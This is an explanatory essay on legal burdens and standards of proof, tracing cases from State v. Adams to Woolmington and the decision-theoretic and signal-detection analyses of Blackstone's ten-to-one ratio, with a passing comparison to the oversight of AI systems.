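# Standards and burdens of proof as a choice between a fact-finder's errors

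## What are burdens and standards of proof?

In law, the burden of proof is one side's duty to establish its case. The standard of proof is how convinced whoever decides the facts must be before that side wins. Courts need both rules because they decide on incomplete evidence, and some of their decisions will be wrong. Better evidence can reduce the total number of mistakes, while burdens and standards mostly affect which mistakes happen more often. People who oversee AI systems face a similar choice between mistakes when a model gives an answer, or a developer claims its system is safe, and nobody can fully check the claim.

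### A stolen horse

An early North Carolina case, *State v. Adams*, illustrates most of the elements of burdens and standards of proof. A horse disappeared in Wake county. Within days a man named Adams had it some sixty miles away, where he sold it and told the buyer he had recently bought it near Edenton, about two hundred miles off. Nobody had seen him take the horse, or even have it in the district where it went missing. The state tried him for horse stealing, which carried the death penalty.

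Adams either stole the horse or did not, and the jury either convicts or acquits him, so the trial can end in four ways.

| | The jury convicts | The jury acquits |
|---|---|---|
| Adams stole the horse | Correct conviction | False acquittal |
| Adams did not steal it | False conviction | Correct acquittal |

The jury is the fact-finder, the person or body that decides what happened (in other trials a judge does this alone). It chooses the verdict, which is the column of the table, without knowing whether the defendant stole the horse, which is the row. A jury that convicts more readily will convict more thieves, but also more people who unknowingly bought a stolen horse. With the same evidence, it can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

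Adams's lawyer argued that there was no proof of a taking in the district, and that Adams might have got the horse from the thief. The first half of that argument concerns what is now called the burden of production, the duty to bring forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered. If the prosecution fails to meet it, the judge can end the case before the jury weighs the evidence. The court thought the prosecution had done enough. If a man has a stolen horse so far away, and so soon after the theft, that he must have come straight from the place, a jury may infer that he took it, but it does not have to. Meeting the burden of production gets the prosecution's case to the jury but does not decide the verdict.

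The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the fact-finder remains unconvinced. In a criminal trial, that side is normally the prosecution. The standard of proof is how convinced the jury must be. The court in Adams's case stated it strictly, saying that it would be improper to convict if any circumstance made it probable that he came by the horse honestly. The judges recalled a case from Sir Matthew Hale, the seventeenth-century English judge, in which a thief under pursuit dismounted, asked a man in the road to hold his horse, and left the man to be caught with it. The decisive evidence against Adams was his own story, since he had not had time to take the horse to Edenton and back. The jury found him guilty, and the court sentenced him to death.

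Adams did not have to prove that he bought the horse. The prosecution had the burden of persuasion, so a jury that thought the Edenton story might well be true but could not make up its mind would acquit him. If Adams had the burden, the same undecided jury would convict. The burden of persuasion affects the verdict only when the fact-finder is undecided.

A presumption is a conclusion the fact-finder must start from until enough evidence displaces it. The presumption of innocence means that the jury starts from "Adams did not steal the horse". Some lawyers have thought that this is the burden of persuasion under another name, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Coffin v. United States* (1895). The defendants were accused of helping the president of an Indianapolis bank misapply its funds. The trial judge explained reasonable doubt to the jury at length but refused to mention the presumption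 of innocence. The Court held that this refusal was an error. It reasoned that the presumption is a piece of evidence for the accused, and therefore a cause of reasonable doubt, which is the state of mind that all the evidence leaves behind.

The first half of that is hard to accept literally, because a presumption carries no information about whether these particular men helped to misapply the money. But it has a practical point. A juror could sincerely apply a demanding standard and still begin by supposing that people on trial are usually there for a reason. A judge who gives an instruction on the presumption of innocence tells the juror not to count the accusation itself against the accused, which an instruction on reasonable doubt may not get across.

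### Three standards, or one

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants" and to indicate the importance attached to the decision. The idea draws on Justice Harlan's opinion in *In re Winship*, a 1970 case on reasonable doubt. Courts in the English tradition use two or three standards, which *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) compares with the single standard of continental Europe.

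Suppose the owner of the horse had sued Adams for its value. The standard in an ordinary civil case like this one is the preponderance of the evidence, called the balance of probabilities in England, which requires the claim to be more likely true than not. The owner would win if the evidence favoured the claim even slightly, but would lose if it were evenly balanced. As Lord Denning put it in the English case *Miller v. Minister of Pensions* (1947), if the probabilities are equal, the side with the burden has not discharged it. The burden of persuasion therefore still matters under this standard, the lowest of the three, but only when there is an exact tie.

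The criminal standard, beyond a reasonable doubt, demands much more. A doubt must rest on reason to justify acquittal, so a merely possible or speculative doubt is not enough. A criminal jury could therefore properly acquit Adams of stealing the horse even if a civil jury, on the same evidence, properly made him pay for it. The verdicts would not contradict each other, because the evidence could prove the theft to the civil standard without proving it beyond a reasonable doubt.

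Between the two, American law has a standard called clear and convincing evidence, which applies in some serious civil matters such as fraud and involuntary commitment. In *Addington*, a mother had petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely to a state mental hospital, and the Texas Supreme Court had thought a preponderance of the evidence sufficient. The U.S. Supreme Court held that too much of a person's liberty was at stake for that standard, and required clear and convincing evidence. Whether English law has a middle standard is disputed.

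Continental systems, at least the German and Swiss ones that Schweizer knows best, have no such ladder of standards. The judge must be personally convinced in both civil and criminal cases. The French term for this is *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. In Germany, the judge must also justify the conviction with reasons. The German Federal Supreme Court requires a degree of certainty that is useful in practical life and "silences doubt without completely excluding it". Neither German nor Swiss courts have expressed this standard as a probability. Scholars who do so generally put it above 90%, and a few have gone as high as 99.8%.

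Under the formal rules, a German plaintiff has a far harder time than an American one, but exceptions narrow the gap somewhat. German and Swiss courts relax the standard for facts that are notoriously hard to prove, such as whether a doctor's mistake caused an injury or whether an insured item was really stolen. For preliminary injunctions, they require only that the facts be more probable than not.

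### Twenty, five, ten

The idea that acquitting the guilty is the lesser evil is much older than any of these standards. *Coffin* collects Roman examples, including a rule that accusers must bring proof "clearer than day". Another example concerns the burden of persuasion, some fifteen centuries before lawyers used the phrase. A governor on trial before the emperor Julian simply denied the charge, and the frustrated accuser asked what would become of the guilty if a denial were enough. Julian asked in return what would become of the innocent if an accusation were enough.

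The emperor Trajan had earlier written that it was better to leave a guilty person's crime unpunished than to condemn an innocent one. In *Coffin*, he is writing to Julius Frontonus about people condemned in their absence; in Volokh's *n Guilty Men* (1997), he is writing to Adsidius Severus about people condemned on suspicion. Later writers raised the number of guilty people above one, as Volokh's half-joking but carefully sourced history of the maxim shows. The twelfth-century Jewish jurist Maimonides would acquit a thousand guilty people before putting one innocent person to death. In 1471 the English chief justice John Fortescue preferred that twenty guilty people escape death than that one innocent person be condemned. Hale, two centuries later, said five. In the 1760s William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* became the standard account of English law, wrote that "it is better that ten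 guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer".

None of these men explained his number, and probably none of them meant it as a measurement. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, compared the process to an auction in which each bidder went higher than the last to win public applause. Blackstone's sentence has two possible readings. It may mean that one false conviction is ten times as bad as one false acquittal, which makes ten a cost ratio. Or it may mean that courts should expect to produce ten false acquittals for each false conviction, which makes ten a frequency ratio. A legal system could satisfy one reading and be far from satisfying the other.

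Blackstone's sentence originally had a narrower purpose than it has now. He was discussing presumptive evidence, roughly what lawyers now call circumstantial evidence, and he gave the ten guilty persons as the reason courts should admit such evidence of felony cautiously. He then passes on two rules of Hale's. One is never to convict a man of stealing an unknown person's goods merely because he will not say how he got them, unless there is proof that a theft took place. The other is never to convict anyone of murder or manslaughter until the body is found, since Hale knew of two cases in which the supposed victim turned up alive after the execution. Hale's own "five guilty persons" also comes in a warning about presumptive evidence, so both men were worried about trials like Adams's.

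Fortescue and Hale were also explicitly concerned with executions. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), an article critical of the principle, connects its rise to a period when death was the only penalty for many crimes. Letting ten guilty people go free to spare one innocent person is easier to accept when that person would otherwise be hanged rather than fined.

### The golden thread

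Despite the maxim that it is better for the guilty to escape than for the innocent to suffer, English judges were still telling some defendants to prove their innocence well into the twentieth century. The House of Lords largely ended this practice in *Woolmington v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1935). Reginald Woolmington, 21, had a wife, Violet, 17, who had left him and gone to live with her mother. He sawed the barrels off a shotgun, loaded it, carried it to the house under his coat, and asked her to come back. The gun went off and killed her. He said that he had meant to frighten her by threatening suicide, and that the gun fired by accident as he brought it out. The first jury could not agree. The second convicted him of murder, and he was sentenced to death.

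The judge told the second jury that the Crown must prove beyond reasonable doubt that Violet died at her husband's hands, and that Woolmington must then show that the killing was an accident or something less than murder. The standard of proof on the killing was therefore the modern one. The direction differed from modern law only in giving Woolmington the burden of persuasion on intention, which was the whole dispute in this trial.

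The trial judge had taken his rule from Sir Michael Foster's 1762 textbook, which later textbooks had copied for 170 years. Viscount Sankey, giving the judgment, found no earlier authority for it. He noticed that the old books used "onus" for both the next step in the process of proving and the conclusion of the whole matter, a distinction close to the modern one between the burdens of production and persuasion. If nothing else appears, proof that the accused killed someone may be enough for a jury to find murder, but the accused does not have to satisfy the jury of anything. Woolmington needed only to leave them in reasonable doubt. Sankey argued that if a judge could announce that the onus had shifted and that the prosecution must now win, the judge would be deciding the case instead of the jury.

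Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt the "golden thread" running through English criminal law. He allowed exceptions for the defence of insanity, which the accused must prove, and for any others Parliament enacts. The Lords could have upheld the conviction if the misdirection had made no difference, but they quashed it because they could not say that a properly directed jury would inevitably have convicted. Dyer (2025), in *The Golden Thread of Woolmington*, objects that lawyers celebrate the principle while overlooking that the case arose from domestic violence. She re-examines the facts using a police form for assessing the risk to victims. Her commentary is a reminder that a false acquittal in a case like this one has a victim.

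### Whose protection?

Sankey said that the golden thread was "always to be seen". The legal historian James Whitman gives a less flattering account of the phrase "reasonable doubt" in his book *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008), which he summarises in History News Network's *What Are the Origins of “Reasonable Doubt”?* He argues that the phrase was originally meant to protect the souls of the people who judged the accused, rather than the accused themselves.

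Medieval Christian doctrine held that a judge who imposed death or mutilation while in doubt about guilt committed a mortal sin, and that the safe course for anyone in doubt was not to act. Until 1215 courts could leave hard cases to God through the ordeal, in which a priest blessed hot iron or cold water and the verdict depended on how the accused's body responded. That year a Church council forbade clergy to take part. The moral danger then fell on jurors in England and mainly on judges on the continent, where canon lawyers developed the maxim *in dubio pro reo*, "in doubt you must decide for the defendant". Whitman finds that English jurors still feared this danger in the late eighteenth century. He argues that judges began to speak of reasonable doubt in the 1780s to make convictions easier, by reassuring jurors that they could safely ignore a mere scruple, though they had to obey a reasonable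 doubt.

This sounds like the reverse of the modern understanding, but the effect of "reasonable doubt" depends largely on what a juror would do without it. The standard makes conviction easier if the juror would otherwise acquit on any doubt at all, and harder if the juror would otherwise convict whenever guilt seemed more likely than not. The philosopher William Paley complained in 1785 about jurors of the first sort, who would not condemn anyone while the slightest possibility of innocence remained.

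The legal historian Thomas Gallanis, in *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial* (2009), admires Whitman's book but is not convinced by its account of the 1780s. The earliest known reasonable doubt instructions come from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where in 1784 a judge told the jury trying Richard Corbett for arson that a reasonable doubt "ought to decide in favor of the prisoner". But printed trial reports became much fuller at about that time, so judges may have been giving such instructions for years before anyone recorded them. Whitman suggests that jurors needed more coaxing to convict because the American Revolution had stopped Britain from transporting convicts to the colonies, which raised the stakes of a guilty verdict. Gallanis replies that hard labour and prison, neither of them a punishment of blood, were replacing transportation. He suspects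 that the growing role of lawyers in felony trials played some part in the standard's emergence, and grants that the standard protected jurors as well as defendants.

Even a partial version of Whitman's thesis fits poorly with the account in *Addington*, in which a society decides how much confidence it wants and sets the standard to match. The judges of the 1780s may not have been choosing between false convictions and false acquittals. Their formula still affected the balance between the two, and later courts supplied the reasons for it. The formula also applied to only some defendants. Gallanis notes that in the same period people accused of misdemeanours, in quick trials without a jury, faced what the historian Bruce Smith has called a "presumption of guilt".

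## How does the cost of each error set the standard?

A juror who thinks Adams probably stole the horse risks a mistake with either verdict. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan suggested treating this as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. The fact-finder judges how likely each mistake is, weights it by how bad it would be, and chooses the verdict with the lower expected cost. The costs of the two mistakes then determine the standard of proof.

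### The threshold

Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, as the fact-finder sees it once all the evidence is in. Let C1 be the cost of a false conviction and C2 the cost of a false acquittal. A conviction is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, which has probability 1 − P, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C1. An acquittal is a mistake only if the defendant is guilty, so its expected cost is P × C2. Convicting is at least as good as acquitting when

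(1 − P) × C1 ≤ P × C2,

which rearranges to

P ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2).

Kaplan wrote the same rule in different symbols. *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes on his article, gives it as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Di is the "disutility" of convicting an innocent person and Dg that of acquitting a guilty one. In either version only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to say how bad a false conviction is in dollars or years of life.

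| Cost of a false conviction : cost of a false acquittal | Threshold for conviction | Highest acceptable chance that the defendant is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 3:1 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| 10:1 | about 0.91 | 1 in 11 |
| 100:1 | about 0.99 | 1 in 101 |

If Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty persons to one innocent is read as a ratio of costs, the threshold for conviction is therefore about 91%. Maimonides's ratio of a thousand to one gives 99.9%. Otto von Bismarck reportedly said that it was better for ten innocent men to suffer than for one guilty man to escape, which would have courts convict anyone at least 9% likely to be guilty. These thresholds do not by themselves determine how often each error would occur.

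A threshold of 0.50 minimises the expected number of errors, and if the two errors cost the same, it also minimises the expected cost. Suppose a hundred defendants come to trial, and the evidence makes each 70% likely to be guilty. If that estimate is right, thirty are innocent, so convicting them all produces thirty errors and acquitting them all produces seventy. Convicting produces fewer expected errors whenever the probability of guilt is above one half, and acquitting does whenever it is below.

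At a cost ratio of 10:1, the same hundred defendants should all go free. Convicting them would produce 30 false convictions, which do as much harm as 300 false acquittals, while acquitting them would produce only 70 false acquittals. The court would make more than twice as many errors by acquitting, but they would do less harm. This assumes fact-finders judge the probabilities accurately. If jurors trust prosecutors too much, for example, a threshold somewhat above 0.50 could correct for that and reduce the total number of errors.

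### What counts as a cost

A verdict is a choice between two outcomes, so the cost of a wrong verdict is the difference in value between it and the right verdict for the same defendant. How bad the error is in itself is not enough to set C1 or C2. C1 is the value of acquitting an innocent person minus the value of convicting that person. C2 is the value of convicting a guilty person minus the value of acquitting that person. Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, derives the threshold this way, by setting the expected value of a conviction equal to that of an acquittal and solving for P.

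*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971), a critique of mathematical methods in the legal process, discusses Kaplan's model in its second part and includes an example that shows what the subtraction does. A juror assigns a value of 1 to the best of the four possible outcomes, convicting a guilty person, and 0 to the worst, convicting an innocent one. The juror values the other two by comparing them with gambles. Rating a correct acquittal at 2/3 means finding it exactly as good as a bet with a 2/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst. Suppose the juror rates a false acquittal at 1/2.

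This juror now rates a false conviction at 0, the bottom of the scale, and a false acquittal at 1/2. The value of getting the verdict right is therefore C1 = 2/3 − 0 = 2/3 when the defendant is innocent, and C2 = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 when the defendant is guilty. This gives a threshold of 4/7, or about 57%. The threshold is this low, even though the juror rates a false conviction as the worst outcome, because C1 is only slightly larger than C2.

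Tribe suggests that a juror might rate a correct acquittal as low as 2/3 out of regret that an innocent person had to go through a trial and that the real offender is still at large. Both are equally true if the jury convicts the innocent defendant, so a consistent juror would lower the values of both outcomes by the same amount, and the reductions would cancel. Tribe worries that real jurors would not be so consistent. A juror who hopes that the police have caught the right person may both read the evidence more favourably to the prosecution and settle on a lower threshold.

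The costs also vary from case to case. Dale (2022), in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, uses a simpler version in which each correct conviction has a benefit R, each false conviction has a cost W, and acquittals have neither. The threshold is then W/(R + W), the same formula with C1 = W and C2 = R. Dale sees little reason for W and R to be the same for every crime, so one fixed threshold may not maximize the benefit to society.

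Kaplan accepted this, and thought the necessary probability would differ even between defendants charged with the same crime. He approved of keeping a defendant's criminal record from jurors, although someone with several earlier convictions may have less to lose from another. But he objected to withholding mandatory minimum sentences from them, because a juror needs to know the sentence to judge the cost of a mistake. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes call this apparently inconsistent, and that seems right, because both facts are relevant if expected cost determines the verdict. The law usually excludes the record on the ground that people should be tried only for the crime charged, but none of the four values in the calculation reflects that reason.

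### The Supreme Court's version

Two years after Kaplan's article, the same reasoning appeared in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A New York family court judge had found that a twelve-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's purse in a locker. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." He sent the boy to a training school, where the state could have kept him until he was eighteen. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases, and also when a state accuses a child of an act that would be a crime if an adult committed it.

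Justice Harlan agreed, and wrote separately to explain what a standard of proof is for. He argued that because the standard affects how often each kind of error occurs, the choice of standard should reflect the errors' "comparative social disutility". The phrase is close to Kaplan's vocabulary, and Harlan cites Kaplan's article in a footnote. He thought a preponderance was appropriate in an ordinary suit for money, because a mistake in favour of one side is no more serious than a mistake in favour of the other. In a criminal case, he considered it far worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty.

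Harlan did not say how much worse. Tribe objects that his argument therefore shows only that a prosecutor should have to prove more than a civil plaintiff, a requirement that clear and convincing evidence, or a probability of 90%, would satisfy. The majority had asked for something closer to certainty, for reasons that go beyond the two errors. It wanted the public to respect the criminal law, and people to feel confident in their ordinary affairs that the government could not convict them without strong proof. One could count those benefits as part of C1, but they depend on what people believe about the standard as well as on how many innocent people it protects.

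Nine years later, in *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained how each standard allocates the risk of error. The two sides in a suit over money share the risk roughly equally, while in a criminal case society "imposes almost the entire risk of error upon itself". The Court reasoned that a person facing indefinite commitment to a mental hospital should not have to share the risk equally with the state, because the possible injury to them is much greater than the possible harm to the state.

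This explains why the Court required more than a preponderance. Its reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt mostly fit the formula too. Doctors keep observing a committed patient, and family and friends keep asking questions, so somebody may well correct a mistaken commitment. That makes C1 smaller than in a criminal case. A severely ill person whom the court wrongly releases goes without treatment and is not really free, which makes C2 larger.

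The Court also reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for the state to meet the criminal standard reliably. This reason fits the formula less well, because the formula sets the threshold only by the harm each error does, and weak evidence does not make it less harmful to lock up a healthy person. If proof is hard to get, the threshold stays the same and the state loses more often.

In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Court also required clear and convincing evidence before a state may permanently end parents' rights to their child.

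### Why should a false conviction cost more?

The algebra turns a cost ratio into a standard, but the ratio has to come from outside the algebra. Harlan treated it as a fundamental value of American society and did not argue for it, but it needs an argument because false acquittals also have victims.

The philosopher Larry Laudan has tried to estimate the harm each error does, and Walen goes through his figures in detail. Laudan estimates that someone falsely acquitted of a violent crime commits, on average, seven more violent crimes during the 3.6 years that a convicted person would typically have spent in prison. Any seven such crimes have an 11% chance of including a homicide and a 44% chance of including a rape. Laudan suggests that we could reasonably regard the seven crimes as about as bad as imprisoning one innocent person. A false conviction usually leaves the real criminal free too,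 so it does both harms. That makes it twice as bad as a false acquittal and sets the threshold for conviction at 67%.

These inputs are uncertain. Seven is at the high end of the published estimates, other offenders may commit some of the crimes that a prisoner would have committed, and prisoners attack one another. On the other hand, in some trials everyone agrees who did the act and the dispute is about self-defence or consent, so a false conviction leaves no other culprit at large. Adjusting for all this, Walen gets a standard of about 75%. He also shows that tripling the harm assigned to a false conviction would raise the standard to 90%, roughly what most people understand by reasonable doubt. The standard therefore depends heavily on how much weight the punishment of an innocent person should get.

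Many people think a false conviction should weigh heavily because the state inflicts that harm itself, whereas it only fails to prevent the crimes of someone it wrongly acquits, and most of us judge causing harm more severely than allowing it. Walen replies that this distinction matters mainly for people, who have their own lives to lead and may refuse to sacrifice them for strangers. A state has no life of its own and exists to serve its citizens, including those whom criminals will attack. He thinks an innocent defendant's claim not to be harmed is only slightly stronger than a potential victim's claim to protection. The law sometimes allows people to harm a few to save more, and most people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people towards one.

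The reply shows that the state's role alone cannot raise the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1. But the trolley comparison may understate the difference. The five people on the track will certainly die, while an acquitted defendant's future crimes are only predicted, and the defendant would still have to choose to commit them. A state that punishes because of such a prediction is close to practicing preventive detention.

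Another reason is that a conviction condemns the defendant as a wrongdoer. The philosopher Antony Duff argues that a fact-finder must therefore know that the defendant is guilty. Probable guilt might be enough for damages, which only settle who pays for a harm that has already happened. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out that a court that refuses damages leaves the plaintiff to bear the loss, whereas a court that acquits does not have to punish anyone else.

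Walen once defended a similar view in print but now rejects it. His best objection concerns a bystander who sees a deadly fight and must decide whether to kill one of the two people to save the other. If she kills the victim because she mistook him for the attacker, she wrongs him terribly. If she has identified the attacker correctly but does nothing, an innocent person dies. How sure she needs to be depends on both possibilities, not only on what she owes to the person she might kill. A court deciding whether to condemn someone is in a similar position, because other people need its protection. This is a good answer to the claim that condemnation requires near certainty, but it does not refute the more modest claim that the stigma of a conviction is a serious harm and belongs in C1 along with the years in prison.

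Walen's own justification begins with what can happen when every consequence counts in setting the standard. Suppose that each execution of a murderer deterred ten murders. A false acquittal would then allow ten murders, while a false conviction would kill one innocent person. The threshold for conviction would fall to a 1/11 probability of guilt, and courts would execute people who were probably innocent. Walen thinks the link between punishment and guilt would then be a mere pretense.

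He is a retributivist, which means he believes the state may punish only people who deserve it. In his view, the benefits of deterring crime and locking up dangerous people can help justify punishing someone only if that person is guilty. His new step is to apply the same restriction to the standard of proof. If those benefits could lower the standard, the state could get around the requirement of guilt by making guilt easy to prove. C2 should therefore include only the value of giving guilty people the punishment they deserve, while C1 includes the full harm of punishing an innocent person.

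Walen argues that deserved punishment has a real but small value apart from its useful effects. He imagines a rapist whom an accident has left harmless. The rapist lives in comfort but regularly plays a prisoner at a film studio, so that the public believes he is in prison and others are deterred. Most people would still want him punished, so deserved punishment must be worth something. But people also admire mercy, and governments leave serious crimes unprosecuted because they would rather spend the money on roads and schools. Walen puts the threshold for conviction at about 90% and grants that others could reasonably choose a different figure, provided it is below 99% and well above the civil standard.

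On this account, one standard can work for most crimes. A more serious crime makes it more important to punish the guilty, but it also carries a longer sentence, which makes a wrongful conviction a worse injustice. The death penalty is an exception and calls for an unusually high standard because an execution is irreversible.

Critics of an earlier retributive argument have said that the duties to punish the guilty and to spare the innocent are equally binding, which would support a standard close to a preponderance of the evidence. Walen answers that an innocent person has a right not to be punished, whereas nobody has a right that a guilty person be punished. That seems correct. A more serious problem for his account is the future victims of people whom courts falsely acquit. He rejected the argument from condemnation because it ignored these victims, but his own account excludes them on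 principle, because he holds that the state must not punish people without properly establishing their guilt. That reason supports a minimum standard better than it supports ignoring the victims. For instance, a rule that the threshold may never fall below 75% would also stop courts from executing people who were probably innocent.

### Should jurors see the number?

Tribe would find it disturbing if a jury followed the formula openly and announced that it was 95% sure of the defendant's guilt, and that this was enough. The jury would be telling the accused that it preferred a one-in-twenty risk of convicting an innocent person to demanding better proof. He admits that jurors who feel as sure as they can be will also convict some innocent people. But he sees a large difference between making such mistakes while trying to avoid them and instructing jurors to aim at a particular rate of error.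 He thinks the vagueness of "reasonable doubt" is a deliberate compromise. Courts cannot insist on absolute certainty, but he thinks that saying exactly how much less they will accept would do too much harm. The public might become more casual about convicting innocent people, and everyone might feel less safe from a wrongful conviction.

Walen replies that accepting a known risk of harm is not the same as intending the harm. Police may arrest people on probable cause, which is far short of certainty, and nobody thinks this means they intend to arrest innocent people. This answers the charge that a numerical standard is immoral, which Tribe raises without insisting on it. It does less to answer his claim about what a number would communicate to the public. Walen thinks people could probably accept a number without becoming disillusioned, since most judges are willing to state one when asked,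 and jurors in practice seem content with a standard close to a preponderance. These observations support him only indirectly, because neither shows how the public would react if courts announced a number.

Tribe also argues that the formula leaves out how a court reaches its verdict. Lynching an innocent man is worse than mistakenly convicting him after a fair trial, although the error is the same. Likewise, it may be worse to convict an innocent person while acknowledging a substantial doubt than to convict one whose guilt seemed practically certain. C1 would then depend on P, so the equation can have two solutions between 0 and 1, and there may be no single threshold above which a jury should convict.

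He proposes separating the people who choose the standard from the people who apply it. If anyone uses a model like Kaplan's, it should be the lawmaker. Jurors who weighed the costs of error for each defendant would demand less proof against people with bad reputations, and they would be choosing the standard while already hoping for a particular verdict. A legislature chooses before it knows who the defendants will be. The separation also removes Kaplan's difficulty about criminal records, since jurors who are not weighing costs need not know how much a particular defendant has to lose.

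Kaplan did not want to give jurors a figure, because he thought asking for a probability of 99.5% would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in two hundred. Lawmakers could avoid that by weighing the errors numerically and then instructing the jury in words. Walen is open to a target probability set by legislators or judges, but he also sees a case for leaving the moral weighing to well-instructed jurors, who bring the community's sense of justice to the trial. He would first test such an instruction on mock juries. If they set the standard too low or too high, he would consider telling jurors that they must be "firmly convinced", or even giving them a target probability.

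Jurors can apply a standard only as precisely as they can judge evidence. Walen expects them to tell fairly reliably whether guilt is about 50%, 70% or 90% likely, but not to distinguish reliably between 90% and 95%. If he is right, jurors could act on the difference between cost ratios of 3:1 and 10:1, but probably not between 10:1 and 20:1, whose thresholds are 91% and 95%.

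## Does a ten-to-one standard produce ten false acquittals for each false conviction?

If one false conviction does as much harm as ten false acquittals, a jury should convict only when it is at least 91% sure of guilt. Michael DeKay showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) that juries applying this threshold can produce any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, and can even convict more innocent people than they acquit guilty ones. Many lawyers and social scientists have mistakenly assumed that the ratio would be ten to one.

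The ratio of false acquittals to false convictions depends not only on the standard of proof but also on the base rate, meaning the share of defendants who are guilty, and on how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent. If every defendant who comes to trial is guilty, all the errors are false acquittals. If the evidence always pointed clearly to the truth, there would be no errors of either kind.

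### Two bell curves

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise, can be used to calculate the ratio. Suppose someone scores the strength of the evidence against each defendant on a single scale. Adams, with his impossible story about Edenton, would score high. Most innocent people would score low, but an unlucky few would score high, like the man in Hale's story who was left holding the thief's horse. Some thieves would score low because they were careful.

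If the scores of innocent and guilty defendants form two bell curves of the same width, with the guilty defendants' curve further up the scale, the distance between the peaks measures how informative the evidence is. The theory calls this distance d' ("d-prime") and measures it in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the evidence does not distinguish the two groups. When d' is 1, even a cutoff halfway between the peaks puts 31% of each group on the wrong side. That share falls to 16% when d' is 2 and 7% when d' is 3.

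The jury convicts everyone who scores above a cutoff. Convicting an innocent person is a false conviction, which signal detection theory calls a false alarm and medicine calls a false positive. Acquitting a guilty person who scores below the cutoff is a false acquittal, or miss.

The next step is to find the cutoff that matches a 91% threshold. Put the peak of the innocent curve at 0 and the peak of the guilty curve at d'. At any score x, the guilty curve is e^(d'x − d'²/2) times as high as the innocent curve. Multiplying this by the odds of guilt before the evidence (the number of guilty defendants divided by the number of innocent ones) gives the odds of guilt after it. A threshold of 10/11 means odds of 10 to 1, so the cutoff is the score at which

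prior odds × e^(d'x − d'²/2) = 10,

which rearranges to

x = d'/2 + ln(10 / prior odds) / d'.

If half of 1,000 defendants are guilty and d' is 2, the prior odds are 1, so the cutoff is 1 + 2.30/2, or 2.15. An innocent defendant has a 1.6% chance of scoring above the cutoff, which makes about 8 false convictions among the 500 innocent defendants. Guilty defendants' scores center on 2, just below the cutoff, so a guilty defendant has a 56% chance of scoring below it. That makes 280 false acquittals, or about 36 for each false conviction.

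The same calculation with other base rates and values of d' gives very different results, even though the jury always applies a threshold of 10/11.

| Guilty and innocent defendants | d' | Cutoff | False convictions | False acquittals | False acquittals per false conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1 | 2.80 | 1.3 | 482 | about 380 |
| 500 and 500 | 2 | 2.15 | 7.9 | 280 | about 36 |
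| 500 and 500 | 3 | 2.27 | 5.8 | 116 | about 20 |
| 900 and 100 | 2 | 1.05 | 14.6 | 155 | about 11 |
| 990 and 10 | 1 | −1.79 | 9.6 | 2.6 | about 0.27 |

With 900 guilty defendants and a d' of 2, the ratio happens to be close to Blackstone's ten. With 990 guilty defendants and weak evidence, the jury starts out 99% sure of guilt, and the evidence rarely favours the defendant enough to bring it below 91%. The jury therefore convicts almost everyone, including nearly all of the ten innocent people, and makes almost four false convictions for each false acquittal.

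In the model, the ten-to-one ratio holds only at the cutoff. Of every eleven defendants who score exactly 2.15 in the worked example, ten are guilty and one is innocent. If the jury raised its cutoff slightly, it would free ten more guilty people for each innocent person it spared. The cost ratio sets this trade-off for borderline defendants, but the frequency ratio covers all defendants, most of whom are not borderline. The jury in the worked example convicts 220 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, so more than 96% of its convictions are correct.

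### Moving the cutoff and improving the evidence

If the jury in the worked example had used the civil standard, the cutoff would have been 1, halfway between the peaks, and the jury would have made about 79 errors of each kind. Raising the standard to 10/11 prevents 71 false convictions and adds about 200 false acquittals. Any increase in the standard reduces false convictions and adds false acquittals, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal.

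Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. When d' rises from 2 to 3 and the threshold stays the same, false convictions fall from 8 to 6 and false acquittals from 280 to 116. But when d' rises from 1 to 2, false convictions increase from about 1 to 8, because a jury with very weak evidence is almost never 91% sure and convicts only 18 of the 500 guilty defendants. If the court instead kept the old cutoff of 2.80, false convictions would not increase, and false acquittals would still fall from 482 to 394.

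The calculation also assumes that jurors know the base rate and use it, which the presumption of innocence arguably forbids. The odds they start from can matter as much as the standard. Suppose that 90% of defendants are guilty and d' is 2, but the jurors refuse to count the accusation against anyone and start from even odds. Their cutoff rises from 1.05 to 2.15. Per 1,000 defendants, they make between one and two false convictions and about 504 false acquittals, a ratio of roughly 320 to 1 instead of 11 to 1.

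DeKay thinks the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, and he does not conclude that lawmakers should give up probability thresholds. A legislature that insisted on ten to one would have to change the standard for reasons unrelated to how much harm the errors do, lowering it whenever the police brought in weaker cases against a mix of guilty and innocent suspects and raising it whenever nearly all the suspects were guilty.

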